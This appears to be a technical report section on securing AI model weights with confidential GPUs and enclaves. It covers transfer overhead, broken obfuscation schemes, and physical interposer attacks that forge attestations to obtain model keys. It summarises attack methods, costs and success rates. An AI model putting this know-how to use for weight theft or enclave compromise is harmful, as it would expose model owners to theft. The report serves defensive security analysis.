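Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for sealed weights. Inference GPUs run the model to produce answers, a program scores the answers, and training GPUs use the scores to adjust the weights. The inference GPUs must then load the new weights, which can happen thousands of times in one training run.

Following the full update procedure at every training step is impractical. Since the software stays the same during a run, the training and inference enclaves could attest to each other once and agree on temporary keys for transferring weights between them. The owner would then sign and approve only the versions that leave the training system.

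Repeated transfers are already slow without sealing. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, reports that GPUs in one production system sat idle for up to 27% of the run while waiting for weights. If sealing tripled the length of those transfers and changed nothing else, a run with 27% idle time would take 54% longer. When training and inference both pause for the update, the slowest receiver determines how long the pause lasts (*When Shards Fly*, 2026), so one slow link holds up every GPU.

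#### An estimate for a trillion-parameter model

The AI company Perplexity has published one of the fastest transfer times. Its *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sent the roughly one trillion weights of Kimi K2, unsealed, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. Each training GPU wrote directly into the inference GPUs' memory over the network, a method that confidential mode blocks.

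A sealed transfer would have to go through the CPUs at both ends. The inference GPUs store each weight in one byte, and each group of 32 splits one copy of the model, so the 128 GPUs hold four copies and each receives about 31 GB. The 256 training GPUs send 4 TB in total, or about 16 GB each.

| Sealed link speed | Leaving the training GPUs | Entering the inference GPUs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
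| 10 GB/s | 1.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 3.1–4.7 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s | 4.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 8.9–13.4 seconds |

The lower totals assume that the two stages overlap completely, and the higher totals assume that they don't overlap at all. At 10 GB/s, which is also about the rate Yin and Wang measured on an H200, sealing would make the transfer take roughly 2.5 to 4 times as long.

The true figure could be higher, because the training GPUs in Perplexity's system reassemble each weight from pieces held by 16 GPUs before sending it. Each machine has eight GPUs, so some of those pieces also cross the network. Licker and colleagues found that reassembly already took 0.5 of the 1.2 seconds. Using many contexts per GPU could lower the figure again.

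Jiang and colleagues measured how long GPUs sit idle when unencrypted weights are transferred directly and when they pass through CPU memory. For a 61 GB model on four H100 servers, the GPUs were idle for an average of 138 milliseconds per direct transfer. Staging the weights in CPU memory at both ends was meant to let the GPUs keep working, but it raised the average to 609 milliseconds. Sealing requires a similar detour, and encryption makes it slower.

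Slower software steps can hide much of this delay. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB to six copies of a model after every training step. The network could deliver the data to each receiving machine in 0.7 seconds, but an update takes 15–18 seconds because the system must gather, convert and load the weights. With four GPUs per copy, each GPU would receive 65 GB, which would take 6.5 seconds over an encrypted link at 10 GB/s. That would lengthen the update by about 40% at most, if the sending side kept up. If all 260 GB had to leave through one GPU's encrypted link, sending alone would take 26 seconds.

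#### Hiding the transfer or shrinking it

Some systems keep training while new weights are being transferred. The one described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) accepts answers produced by a model up to ten training steps old. Such a system could tolerate a transfer of several seconds, although inference still pauses while the new weights load. Under sealing, the transfer would also compete with the server's own commands on the encrypted link, as restored context did in Yin and Wang's tests.

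Sending only the weights that changed looks more promising. The training GPUs keep a precise copy of the model, in which nearly every weight changes at each step. The inference GPUs use a rounded copy, and most changes are too small to alter the rounded number. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that under five reinforcement-learning methods, less than 1% of a 30-billion-parameter model's rounded weights changed per update. Its system sends the position and new value of each changed weight, which gives the inference GPUs exactly the same model as a full transfer would.

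Across models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, this made the data 32 to 54 times smaller before compression. The smaller reduction, 32-fold, would still cut the 31 GB in the Kimi K2 estimate to about 1 GB per GPU, which would take about 0.1 seconds at 10 GB/s. Fixed delays would then matter more than encryption speed.

Hu and colleagues tested updates over a slow network, though not with sealed GPUs. With direct GPU-to-GPU transfers over the network switched off, each GPU averaged 2.8 GB/s, which is below the lowest sealed speed above. A full update of a 106-billion-parameter model took 45.6 seconds, while an update with only the changes took 2.3 seconds. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a similar saving for a 7-billion-parameter model, with updates of 108 MB instead of 14 GB.

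The saving depends on small training steps and on rounding. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 130-fold to 79-fold at a higher learning rate, which makes each step larger. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes weights in a different pattern, so the saving may not be as large for a new release made that way.

Sending changes can also create more copies to protect. According to *AReaL-DTE* (2026), several of these systems keep the previous weights to work out what changed. In a sealed system, those copies have to stay in protected memory or be encrypted before they are stored. *AReaL-DTE* avoids the extra copy by reconstructing the old values, and Hu and colleagues delete theirs right after the comparison. The receiving enclave also needs to check that it holds the right starting version, because applying the changes to any other version would produce the wrong weights.

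## Whether a small trusted part can protect a large model

Partitioned protection gives disguised weights to an untrusted GPU and relies on a small CPU enclave to undo the disguise. The disguises have to be simple, and in 2026 three research groups showed that most of them reveal enough to rebuild the model.

### Why the enclave needs the GPU

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts the memory of a typical enclave at 16–64 MB for Arm's TrustZone and 128 MB for SGX on client machines. One weight matrix from a layer of Llama-3 8B needs 112 MB at two bytes per weight. Server enclaves can have many gigabytes of memory, so their main limit is slow arithmetic. In an SGX enclave on a Xeon server, multiplying by that matrix took over 70 ms. The model has 32 layers, so even one such matrix per layer would add more than two seconds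 to every token. The test code ran on a single processor thread, and better code would be faster, but still far slower than a GPU.

TZ-LLM avoids the problem by bringing the accelerator into the enclave, which not every device allows.

### One layer, step by step

Within each layer, the enclave does the lighter steps, such as normalisation, and shares every large matrix multiplication with the GPU. Suppose a layer's input is (1, 2) and one of its weight matrices has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 1). The correct product is

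(1 × 3 + 2 × 4, 1 × 5 + 2 × 1) = (11, 7).

The enclave swaps the two columns before it gives the matrix to the GPU. The GPU then computes (7, 11), and the enclave swaps the two numbers back. The GPU does all four multiplications. With an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the GPU does 67 million multiplications per token, while the enclave only moves 8,192 numbers. At that size, a thief could not find the right order by trial and error.

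Reordering is one of four basic disguises that Zhou and colleagues found in seven published designs. They measured how long an SGX enclave took to undo each disguise for a 768 by 768 matrix and 768 tokens.

| Disguise | What the GPU receives | How the enclave undoes it | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The columns in a secret order | Puts the results back in order | 4.1 ms |
| Scaling | Each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each result by that number | 0.9 ms |
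| Sparse mask | The matrix with a few entries changed | Computes the effect of the changes and subtracts it | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank mask | The matrix plus the product of two narrow ones | Computes the effect of the narrow matrices and subtracts it | 3.1 ms at rank 1 |

The GPU's multiplication took only about 0.24 ms, so undoing even the least demanding disguise took longer. The prototype ran Python inside the enclave, which exaggerates the difference. Still, counting only multiplications underestimates how much time these disguises take.

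### The main designs

The early system DarkneTZ (2020) ran some of a model's layers in the enclave and left the others readable on ordinary hardware, where a thief could copy them. Slalom (2019) introduced masking to hide the user's data from the GPU, but it didn't hide the model. Later designs adapted masking to protect the weights.

*TransLinkGuard* (2024) puts each layer's weights in their own secret order. A layer works only if its input is in the matching order, so the enclave rearranges the numbers passed from one layer to the next. An observer could work out the order by comparing the numbers that enter and leave the enclave. To prevent this, the enclave adds random noise, called a one-time pad, before the GPU multiplies the numbers, and subtracts the noise's effect afterward. The orders and the noise never leave the enclave.

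Saini and colleagues built a version of this protocol for Llama-3 8B, using an SGX enclave and an A100 GPU. It produced 18 tokens a second, compared with 240 for the unprotected model. Their enclave code used one thread, so a commercial version would probably lose less speed.

*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper, broke five older designs and proposed ArrowCloak as a replacement. ArrowCloak scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret mask vector to each, and reorders the result. The enclave keeps the scales, the multiples, the mask vector and the order. Liu and colleagues calculate that for BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, correcting for the mask takes 0.2% of the arithmetic the enclave would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

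The measured overhead looks much worse. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one of BERT-base's 12 blocks took 923 ms under ArrowCloak, of which the GPU accounted for about 6 ms. Undoing the disguise took half the time, and moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 42%.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes part of the model instead of scrambling it. A weight matrix is a sum of simple rank-one pieces, and the largest few carry its main patterns. LoREnc removes the four largest from each protected matrix of the base model. What remains produces nonsense; GPT-2, for example, kept repeating one short fragment. LoREnc puts the missing pieces into the LoRA adapters, and the most important part of each adapter becomes a key, which the device stores in its enclave. With the key, the fine-tuned model gives the same output as before.

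On a smartphone, LoREnc added 0.22% to the running time of one block of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ahn and colleagues tested only one block because the phone had too little memory for the rest. The figure includes the extra arithmetic but not the added time of doing it in an enclave. If a device used the key outside the enclave, a customer who could read the device's memory could rebuild the fine-tuned model. LoREnc is therefore better at stopping people who copy the files than at stopping a licensed customer.

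### What a public base model gives away

Many owners fine-tune a model that anyone can download, and fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Each column of a secret weight matrix then points in almost the same direction as the matching column in the public model.

Suppose the public base in the two-by-two example has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4.9, 1.2). A thief who sees the disguised columns (5, 1) and (3, 4) can match each one to its original by comparing them with the base. Scaling the columns doesn't prevent this, because (50, 10) points the same way as (5, 1). A sparse mask leaves nearly every entry unchanged, and a low-rank mask changes each column in only a few directions.

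In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues used this weakness against five published designs, including TransLinkGuard, LoRO and ArrowCloak, and against a combination of all four disguises. They tested BERT-base, the image model ViT-Base, and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They assumed the attacker had the public base, several differently disguised copies of the same weights, and at most 1% of the task's training data. The enclave stayed secure throughout.

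Depending on the design, the stolen copies averaged 90.0–90.6% accuracy across ten pairs of model and task. An attacker with the real weights would have averaged 91.1%, and one who only fine-tuned the public base model on the same data would have averaged 62.5%. The disguises therefore protected almost none of what the owner had added.

The tests are limited because each result comes from a single run, the largest model is small by current standards, and every task was classification. A copy that classifies well might not write as well as the original. Zhou and colleagues attacked only the disguised matrices, so their results don't cover other protections that a complete system might add.

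Some designs change the disguise regularly to stop an attacker collecting many observations of the same one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this can make theft easier. Each new disguise gives the attacker another view of the same weights, and comparing the views helps to separate the weights from the disguise. Changing keys often, which is good practice with ordinary encryption, could therefore weaken the protection here.

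### ArrowCloak's shared mask

ArrowCloak is meant to prevent attackers from comparing the protected weights with a public base model. It adds a mask that changes the direction of each weight column. With the mask in place, the older attack in *Game of Arrows* did little better than an attacker with no access to the weights.

But all the columns receive multiples of the same vector. No single column reveals that vector, but a standard statistical method can find it from the whole matrix. Liu and colleagues located its direction to within 0.032 degrees in the three models where they checked. Removing that direction makes the columns resemble those of the public base model again.

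The August 2026 attack covered six model-task pairs across text classification, image classification, medical image segmentation and image generation. It recovered 99.92–100% of the hidden column positions. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4–99.5% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The attacker needed the exact public base model and the disguised weights, but no training data and no access to the running model. Recovering BERT-base took less than 12 seconds.

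The copies of the two image generators were less exact. They kept the main subject of each picture but changed details such as accessories and background patterns.

*Game of Arrows* supported ArrowCloak with a mathematical argument that linked recovering the weights to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers consider hard and have used as the basis for many encryption schemes. The argument would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that it only rewrites ArrowCloak's equations in a form similar to Learning with Errors, which doesn't rule out an easier way to break ArrowCloak. They also built a test model whose weight changes had the bell-shaped distribution that the argument requires, and still recovered 99.9% of the column positions.

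### Noise drawn from a small table

TransLinkGuard's one-time pad can fail even if the model has no public relative. After the GPU does its multiplication, the enclave must subtract the noise's effect from the result. If the noise is fresh, the enclave has to multiply it by the whole weight matrix to compute that effect, which is the work the GPU was meant to take over. In Saini and colleagues' test, Llama-3 8B with fresh noise took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. With eight requests at once, it produced half a token a second.

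A shortcut reduces the wait to 3.6 seconds. At start-up, the enclave prepares a table of ten noise vectors and their effects, and for each input it mixes them in random proportions. Every mixture therefore lies within the same ten dimensions of a 14,336-dimensional space. An attacker who can choose the enclave's inputs can learn those dimensions and filter out the noise, which exposes the secret order.

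Saini and colleagues reported in February 2026 that recovering one layer's secret order takes about 6 minutes for Llama-3 8B and 101 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. The rebuilt 8B model scored the same 82.34% as the original on a set of maths problems, and ran at full speed because it no longer needed the enclave. The attack time grows only in proportion to the size of the table.

They attacked a simulation of the protocol to which they had added the table themselves, because they considered TransLinkGuard too slow without it. The result is strong evidence against using the table but weaker evidence against the published design, which could use fresh noise if its owner accepted the delay.

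The same flaw affects Soter, a 2022 design that mixes hidden test inputs with real ones to check that the GPU is computing correctly. Because Soter builds the tests from a table of ten entries, an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

The owner could also prepare fresh noise in advance on its own secure machines. By Saini and colleagues' figures, one noise vector and its effect take up about 0.07 MB per layer, or roughly 2.2 MB for all 32 layers. Each 2.2 MB set can safely be used for only one token, so a 500-token answer would use about 1.1 GB.

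### Why stronger disguises cost the enclave too much

Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the matrix well. But to remove the effect of these numbers from the GPU's result, the enclave would have to multiply the input by a random matrix as large as the original, so using the GPU would save the enclave no computation.

Liu and colleagues tested masks between these extremes by giving ArrowCloak more than one mask vector. The number of vectors is the mask's rank.

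| Rank of the mask | Agreement between the stolen model and the original | Enclave's work, compared with doing every multiplication itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

BERT-base was classifying reviews as positive or negative, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. The mask protects the model this well only when the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

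This trade-off also applies to larger models. For a square matrix with *n* rows and columns, undoing a mask of rank *r* in the enclave takes 2*rn* multiplications per token, compared with *n*² for the full product. The ratio is 2*r*/*n*, so undoing a mask that covers half of the *n* directions takes as many multiplications as the full product, however large *n* is.

Researchers have tried to avoid this limit with other designs. GroupCover mixes groups of columns together, which hides their individual directions. But it puts similar columns in the same group, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a public base model could help an attacker guess the groups. ShadowNet uses a dense mask. To reduce the enclave's work, it gives the GPU some information about the mask, which an attacker can also see.

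### How the designers respond

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise. It makes each disguised column a mixture of two original columns and also mixes the rows, so no column keeps its direction. The enclave can undo the disguise with a few rounds of reordering and scaling. In their prototype, a BERT-base block took 903 ms, about the same as with ArrowCloak.

Their attack on this disguise produced copies with an average accuracy of 62%, about the same as fine-tuning the public base without seeing the disguised weights. But in two of the nine tests, the disguised weights raised the attacker's accuracy by 9 and 16 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general. ArrowCloak passed the same kind of test in 2025 but failed a year later.

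Ahn and colleagues likewise promise only practical resistance to known methods of recovery, not a cryptographic guarantee. In one test, they tried to repair the damaged image model by fine-tuning it. LoREnc had cut the model's score for matching pictures to captions from 0.267 to 0.118. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised it to 0.159, and 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. The larger run regained about three quarters of the lost score, though Ahn and colleagues describe the result as far below the original. With an older design, NNSplitter, 1,000 examples were enough to restore the full score.

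LoREnc has not been tested against the attacks described above. Removing the largest components of a matrix is the same as adding a low-rank mask, so a public model closely related to the base model would probably help a thief here too.

Some designs aim for provable security rather than practical resistance. *SLIP* (2024) splits each matrix so that the most sensitive part stays on a secure device while an untrusted one does most of the arithmetic. It claims to achieve provable security with no loss of accuracy and little added delay. MOSAIC, released in July 2026, relies on established cryptographic assumptions, including Learning with Errors, to hide the weights.

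*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports MOSAIC's speed in a comparison with its own system for hiding users' prompts. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, MOSAIC uses three untrusted H200 GPUs, and its trusted side spends 43 ms on each token. MOSAIC also adds noise to the outputs and doesn't check the untrusted GPUs' results. A data-centre GPU can read all the weights of a model this size in less than 43 ms, so an owner who has a trusted one might do better to run the whole model on it. A phone has no comparable processor to serve as the trusted side.

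### Where the approach may still suit

Partitioned protection is most likely to work for a model that has no public relative. Liu and colleagues attacked a disguised GPT-2 using another GPT-2 trained separately from scratch. They matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model's accuracy was 51.8% on a two-way task. A developer that trains its own small model for phones is therefore much better placed to use this protection than one that fine-tunes a downloaded model.

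That developer must also keep related models private. An attacker could use an early checkpoint from the same training run as a reference if its weights were close enough. Ahn and colleagues cite a method that reconstructs an unreleased base model from several readable models that its owner fine-tuned from it with LoRA, so one careless release can weaken the protection of the others. Reusing noise is dangerous even if no related model exists.

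The approach can also make sense when casual copying is the main worry, or when a model loses its value within months. An owner who ships a fine-tuned version of a public model to devices without a protected accelerator should assume that a skilled customer can extract a working copy.

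## Whether sealed GPUs hold against someone who has the machine

A sealed GPU protects weights well from an attacker who can only run software on the server, but poorly from one who can also open the case. The weak point is usually the CPU next to the GPU. Researchers have used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. An attacker with that key can forge an attestation, which can be enough to obtain a model's decryption key.

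### Tamper protection in an HSM and a confidential GPU

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that NVIDIA designed its confidential mode to stop "basic" physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but not "sophisticated" ones. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, gives examples of sophisticated attacks: opening the chip's packaging to probe its internal wiring or its memory. HSM makers, by contrast, design for an attacker who tries to get inside the device.

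| | HSM | Confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper detection | Sensors for drilling and for abnormal power or temperature (IBM 4770) | None described in NVIDIA's white paper |
| Erasure of secrets | When the sensors detect an attack | When the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets |
| Certification | Usually FIPS 140-2 or 140-3, Level 3 or higher | Outside the white paper's scope |
| Unencrypted secrets | A few keys, behind the tamper barrier | The whole model, in GPU memory and the compute cores |

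The difference in erasure matters most during an attack. A GPU erases its keys when a session ends, so an attacker who leaves the power on and the virtual machine running never triggers the erasure.

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for devices that encrypt data. At Level 3, a device needs a hard enclosure, or circuits that erase its keys when someone opens a cover. A Level 3 certificate for a GPU's encryption circuits would be little evidence that the weights are safe, because the weights leave those circuits unencrypted and are then stored in the GPU's memory. Thiergart and colleagues require Level 3 only for the devices that encrypt network links between buildings.

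### GPU memory is fenced off, not encrypted

Sources disagree on whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Verma and Drean show them unencrypted there. Asad and Grunseid call them encrypted in one passage and "protected" in another. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, states that confidential mode extends memory encryption to the GPU.

NVIDIA's own documents support Verma and Drean for the server GPUs that run large models. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how data is encrypted on every path into and out of the GPU and decrypted once it arrives. NVIDIA's release notes for August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) list extra encryption for traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips on one product, the RTX PRO 6000, but not on the B200 or the Hopper GPUs.

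NVIDIA leaves the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its server GPUs unencrypted because it is stacked inside the same package as the processor, where common tapping tools can't reach it. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips instead sit on the circuit board, where an attacker could tap their wiring.

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding how a server lays out weights in GPU memory, argues that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much to be practical. The RTX PRO 6000 does encrypt its memory traffic, but it reads memory at less than a quarter of a B300's speed. It is still an open question whether HBM could be encrypted without slowing it too much.

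Without encryption, the weights are protected only by the hardware and firmware that control access to the memory. Rowhammer, an attack in which a program flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, might corrupt the tables that control this access. *GPUThor* (2026) demonstrates Rowhammer on workstation GPUs despite their error correction. But the attacker's program has to run on the GPU, and in confidential mode the whole GPU belongs to one virtual machine. Rowhammer is therefore a greater danger on shared GPUs than on sealed ones.

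### Attacks on the CPU enclave

The CPU's memory is much easier to reach than the GPU's because it comes in removable modules. Four of the five attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket. The details come from Intel (2025), from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, and from the research teams' own accounts of the three later attacks: *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) and *Mior* (2026).

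| Attack | Access and equipment | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer that records DDR4 memory traffic | Attestation keys from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer that redirects DDR4 memory traffic, under €50 | Power to read and change SGX memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Interposer that records DDR5 memory traffic, under $1,000, plus control of the operating system | Intel's attestation key for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
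| DDRop (September 2026) | Low-cost interposer that blocks DDR5 writes, plus control of the server | Forged TDX attestations; interference with Intel and AMD virtual machines |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the hypervisor, with no physical access | Power to read and change AMD virtual machines; forged attestations |

Earlier research put the cost of a recording interposer at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review of these attacks, puts the time for the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes.

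#### Why encrypted memory still leaked

Server processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Someone who records the memory traffic can't decrypt it but can recognise repeats. If a memory location can hold only a few possible values, this is enough to tell which one it holds. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

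The weights are harder to recognise. The processor encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, so at one byte per weight each block contains 16 weights, which have far too many possible combinations for an observer to catalogue. A recording interposer is therefore more useful for stealing keys than for copying a model. Mior and Battering RAM are more direct ways to copy a model, because they expose the readable contents of an enclave's memory, and weights pass through that memory on their way to the GPU.

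DDRop exploits a different weakness. The processor can check that memory decrypts, but not that it is up to date. If the interposer discards a write, the processor later reads the old data and treats it as current. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode, which removes its protection. Their device runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install.

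According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA varies the encryption with every message between the CPU and the GPU, so identical data looks different each time and the receiver rejects replayed messages. Doing the same for a server's whole memory is harder. Chuang and colleagues describe the current scheme for server memory as weaker than Intel's older SGX on client machines, a tradeoff Intel accepted to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

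#### How the makers replied

In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel repeats that it doesn't promise to stop physical attacks of this type. In its statement on the two earlier attacks, Intel said it wouldn't issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. It also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. For attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM, Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode available on its 5th-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

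These replies conflict with NVIDIA's goals. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise that interposers on CPU memory won't be able to leak data or code, but they leave the protection of that memory to the CPU makers, who exclude such interposers from their threat models. A buyer who reads only the white paper could expect a protection that neither NVIDIA nor the CPU makers provide.

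Mior, by contrast, needs no physical access. It interferes with how AMD's security processor sets up memory protection when the server starts, leaving critical protections off. AMD may be able to fix this in firmware. A model owner would then have to make the key service refuse any machine with older firmware.

### Why a forged attestation is worse than a leaked page

A processor manages memory in pages, typically 4 KB each, so a 70 GB model fills about 17 million of them. Reading one page gives an attacker almost none of the model, but an attacker who can forge an attestation can request the 32-byte key that decrypts all of it.

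The key service encrypts the model's key to the one-time public key in the attestation document. An attacker with a stolen signing key can write a document that names the approved program but contains the attacker's own public key. The document passes every check, so the key service gives the attacker the model's key. An HSM behind the key service doesn't prevent this, because it unwraps the key whenever the policy is satisfied. The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but those are in ordinary storage, and the design doesn't rely on keeping them secret.

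An attacker can also run the forgery from any computer. Unless the policy names individual processors, they can break a second-hand processor instead of the one that serves the model. The review of these attacks reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

#### What this means for GPU attestation

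Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no protection at all. They combined forged CPU evidence with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not extract the signing key that NVIDIA builds into each GPU, so the report was still accurate, but it described a GPU that wasn't running the workloads.

That test targeted a notebook-hosting tool and a front end for a language model, both built on Phala's dstack software, not a developer's key service. But NVIDIA describes a process in which a virtual machine receives model decryption keys once the combined CPU and GPU evidence passes, and the CPU half of that evidence can be forged. The result is strong evidence that GPU attestation is no more trustworthy than the CPU enclave beside it.

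The same researchers took a master key from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network. Every validator on the network shares that key, so breaking one machine exposed them all. An owner who keeps copies of a key service in enclaves at several sites takes a similar risk, because the key is only as safe as the least protected site.

Another flaw allows relay attacks, which require no forged attestation. The client checks a genuine enclave's attestation but sends its data to a malicious machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. It probably endangers users' prompts more than sealed weights,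 because only the attested enclave can read the key service's reply.

#### Accepting only known machines

The most practical defence is for the key service to accept only particular processors that the owner knows are in guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting either this defence or a check of the machine's location. Intel notes that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it operates, in a form that works with enclaves from different makers.

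With such a list, an attacker can no longer use a processor bought for the purpose and has to break into a guarded site. But the model owner must again trust the people who run the building, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. The list also does little for a model installed at a customer's site, because the customer's processor has to be on it.

### How today's GPUs compare with RAND's requirements

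Current systems fully satisfy none of the three conditions that RAND sets for enclaves at its two highest security levels:

- **Protection against physical attacks.** Intel and AMD exclude these attacks, and NVIDIA excludes the sophisticated ones.
- **An encryption key that the enclave generates and stores itself.** In the usual design, an outside key service holds the key. An owner can move that service into an enclave, but DDR5 interposers can extract keys from enclaves too.
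- **Only code that someone has specified, audited and signed in advance.** The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and attestation identifies the software in the CPU enclave. But the GPU doesn't check the programs that the CPU enclave sends it.

The second condition can also weaken security on current hardware. An enclave keeps a key out of reach of someone who takes over the owner's cloud account, but an HSM protects the same key better against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware. The safer choice depends on which attacker the owner thinks is more likely.

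### The gaps in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues find three gaps in current accelerators. The first is that Blackwell depends on a CPU enclave. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the confidential virtual machine holds every privilege needed to configure the GPU. Someone who breaks the CPU enclave can therefore configure the GPU without attacking it directly.

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to form its own security domain. Data would arrive encrypted from its source, and only the accelerator would decrypt it, encrypting the results before the host could access them. If the accelerator also attested for itself and received the model's key directly, an interposer on the CPU's memory could read neither the key nor the weights, so TEE.fail and DDRop would no longer expose the model.

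Commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Moving the key to the accelerator would help, because HBM is harder to tap than a memory module, but the weights would still be unencrypted inside the package. Securing them there requires tamper protection around the memory and compute cores.

The last is that nothing stops an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible remedies.

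#### Ascend-CC

In Ascend-CC, the design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips that needs no trusted CPU, the accelerator's firmware verifies each task and the order in which they run. So an approved copy followed by an approved export would fail if that order wasn't part of the agreed workload.

The approved list would be hard to write because a busy language-model server doesn't follow a fixed sequence. Its scheduler changes the batch at every step, moves context in and out of GPU memory and may predict tokens ahead. The list would have to allow for all of this without also allowing a harmful sequence. The chip maker would also have to build the check into its firmware, so an AI developer can't adopt the idea alone.

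#### Verified fused kernels

The other remedy is to allow only a few large "fused" kernels that someone has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. A few kernels have far fewer combinations to check than hundreds do.

This approach doesn't require help from the chip maker, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may be harder to implement. A developer would have to write and verify new kernels whenever the model's architecture or the chip changed. The approach might also make sealed serving faster by reducing the number of kernel launches.

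On current GPUs, however, the CPU enclave would have to enforce the restriction to verified kernels. An attacker who controlled that enclave could submit other kernels, so the restriction protects more against a compromised scheduler or an insider's program than against a compromised CPU. Ascend-CC is stronger in this respect because the accelerator itself enforces the restriction.

### What custody does against each attacker

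#### A remote intruder

Custody works best against someone who breaks into the host over a network, because the intruder finds only encrypted files and traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU also gives only basic health data to the server's separate management controller, which technicians use for remote repairs.

The intruder can't install an interposer, so the best remaining targets are bugs in the serving software inside the enclave and mistakes in the key service's policy. Mior is an exception, because an intruder who takes control of the hypervisor on a vulnerable AMD server could use it remotely.

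#### A cloud administrator

An administrator already has the control over the machine that a remote intruder has to gain. Mior shows that on AMD servers this control can be enough to read a confidential virtual machine. On Intel servers, the attacks in the table also need a device on the motherboard, so the administrator must be able to enter the machine room unobserved. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better for this reason. DDRop makes a brief visit more dangerous, because earlier DDR5 attack equipment was bulky and slowed the memory, which made it easier to notice.

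An administrator can also record encrypted traffic for as long as a virtual machine runs and try to break the key. In its notes, NVIDIA warns of this risk on multi-GPU Hopper servers and says they can't change keys without restarting the virtual machine. In August 2025, sealed B200s had the same limit. Breaking the cipher this way is far less likely than a forged attestation, but restarting the virtual machine periodically is a simple precaution.

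An administrator can switch the server off under any custody arrangement. NVIDIA treats this as out of scope. Switching it off makes the model unavailable to its owner but doesn't expose the weights.

#### A customer who owns the machine

These attacks require control of the operating system, physical access and plenty of time, and the hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers has all three. The equipment costs under $1,000, which is little compared with the value of a leading model. Restricting the key to the hospital's processor doesn't help, because that is the processor the hospital would attack.

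With sealed GPUs, a customer who wants to steal the weights still has to build a hardware attack instead of copying a file. This will deter most customers and make it harder for a dishonest one to claim the theft was an accident. An owner can rely on sealed GPUs, together with a contract and inspections, to protect a model whose theft would be a commercial loss, but not one whose theft would be dangerous.

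#### A state agency

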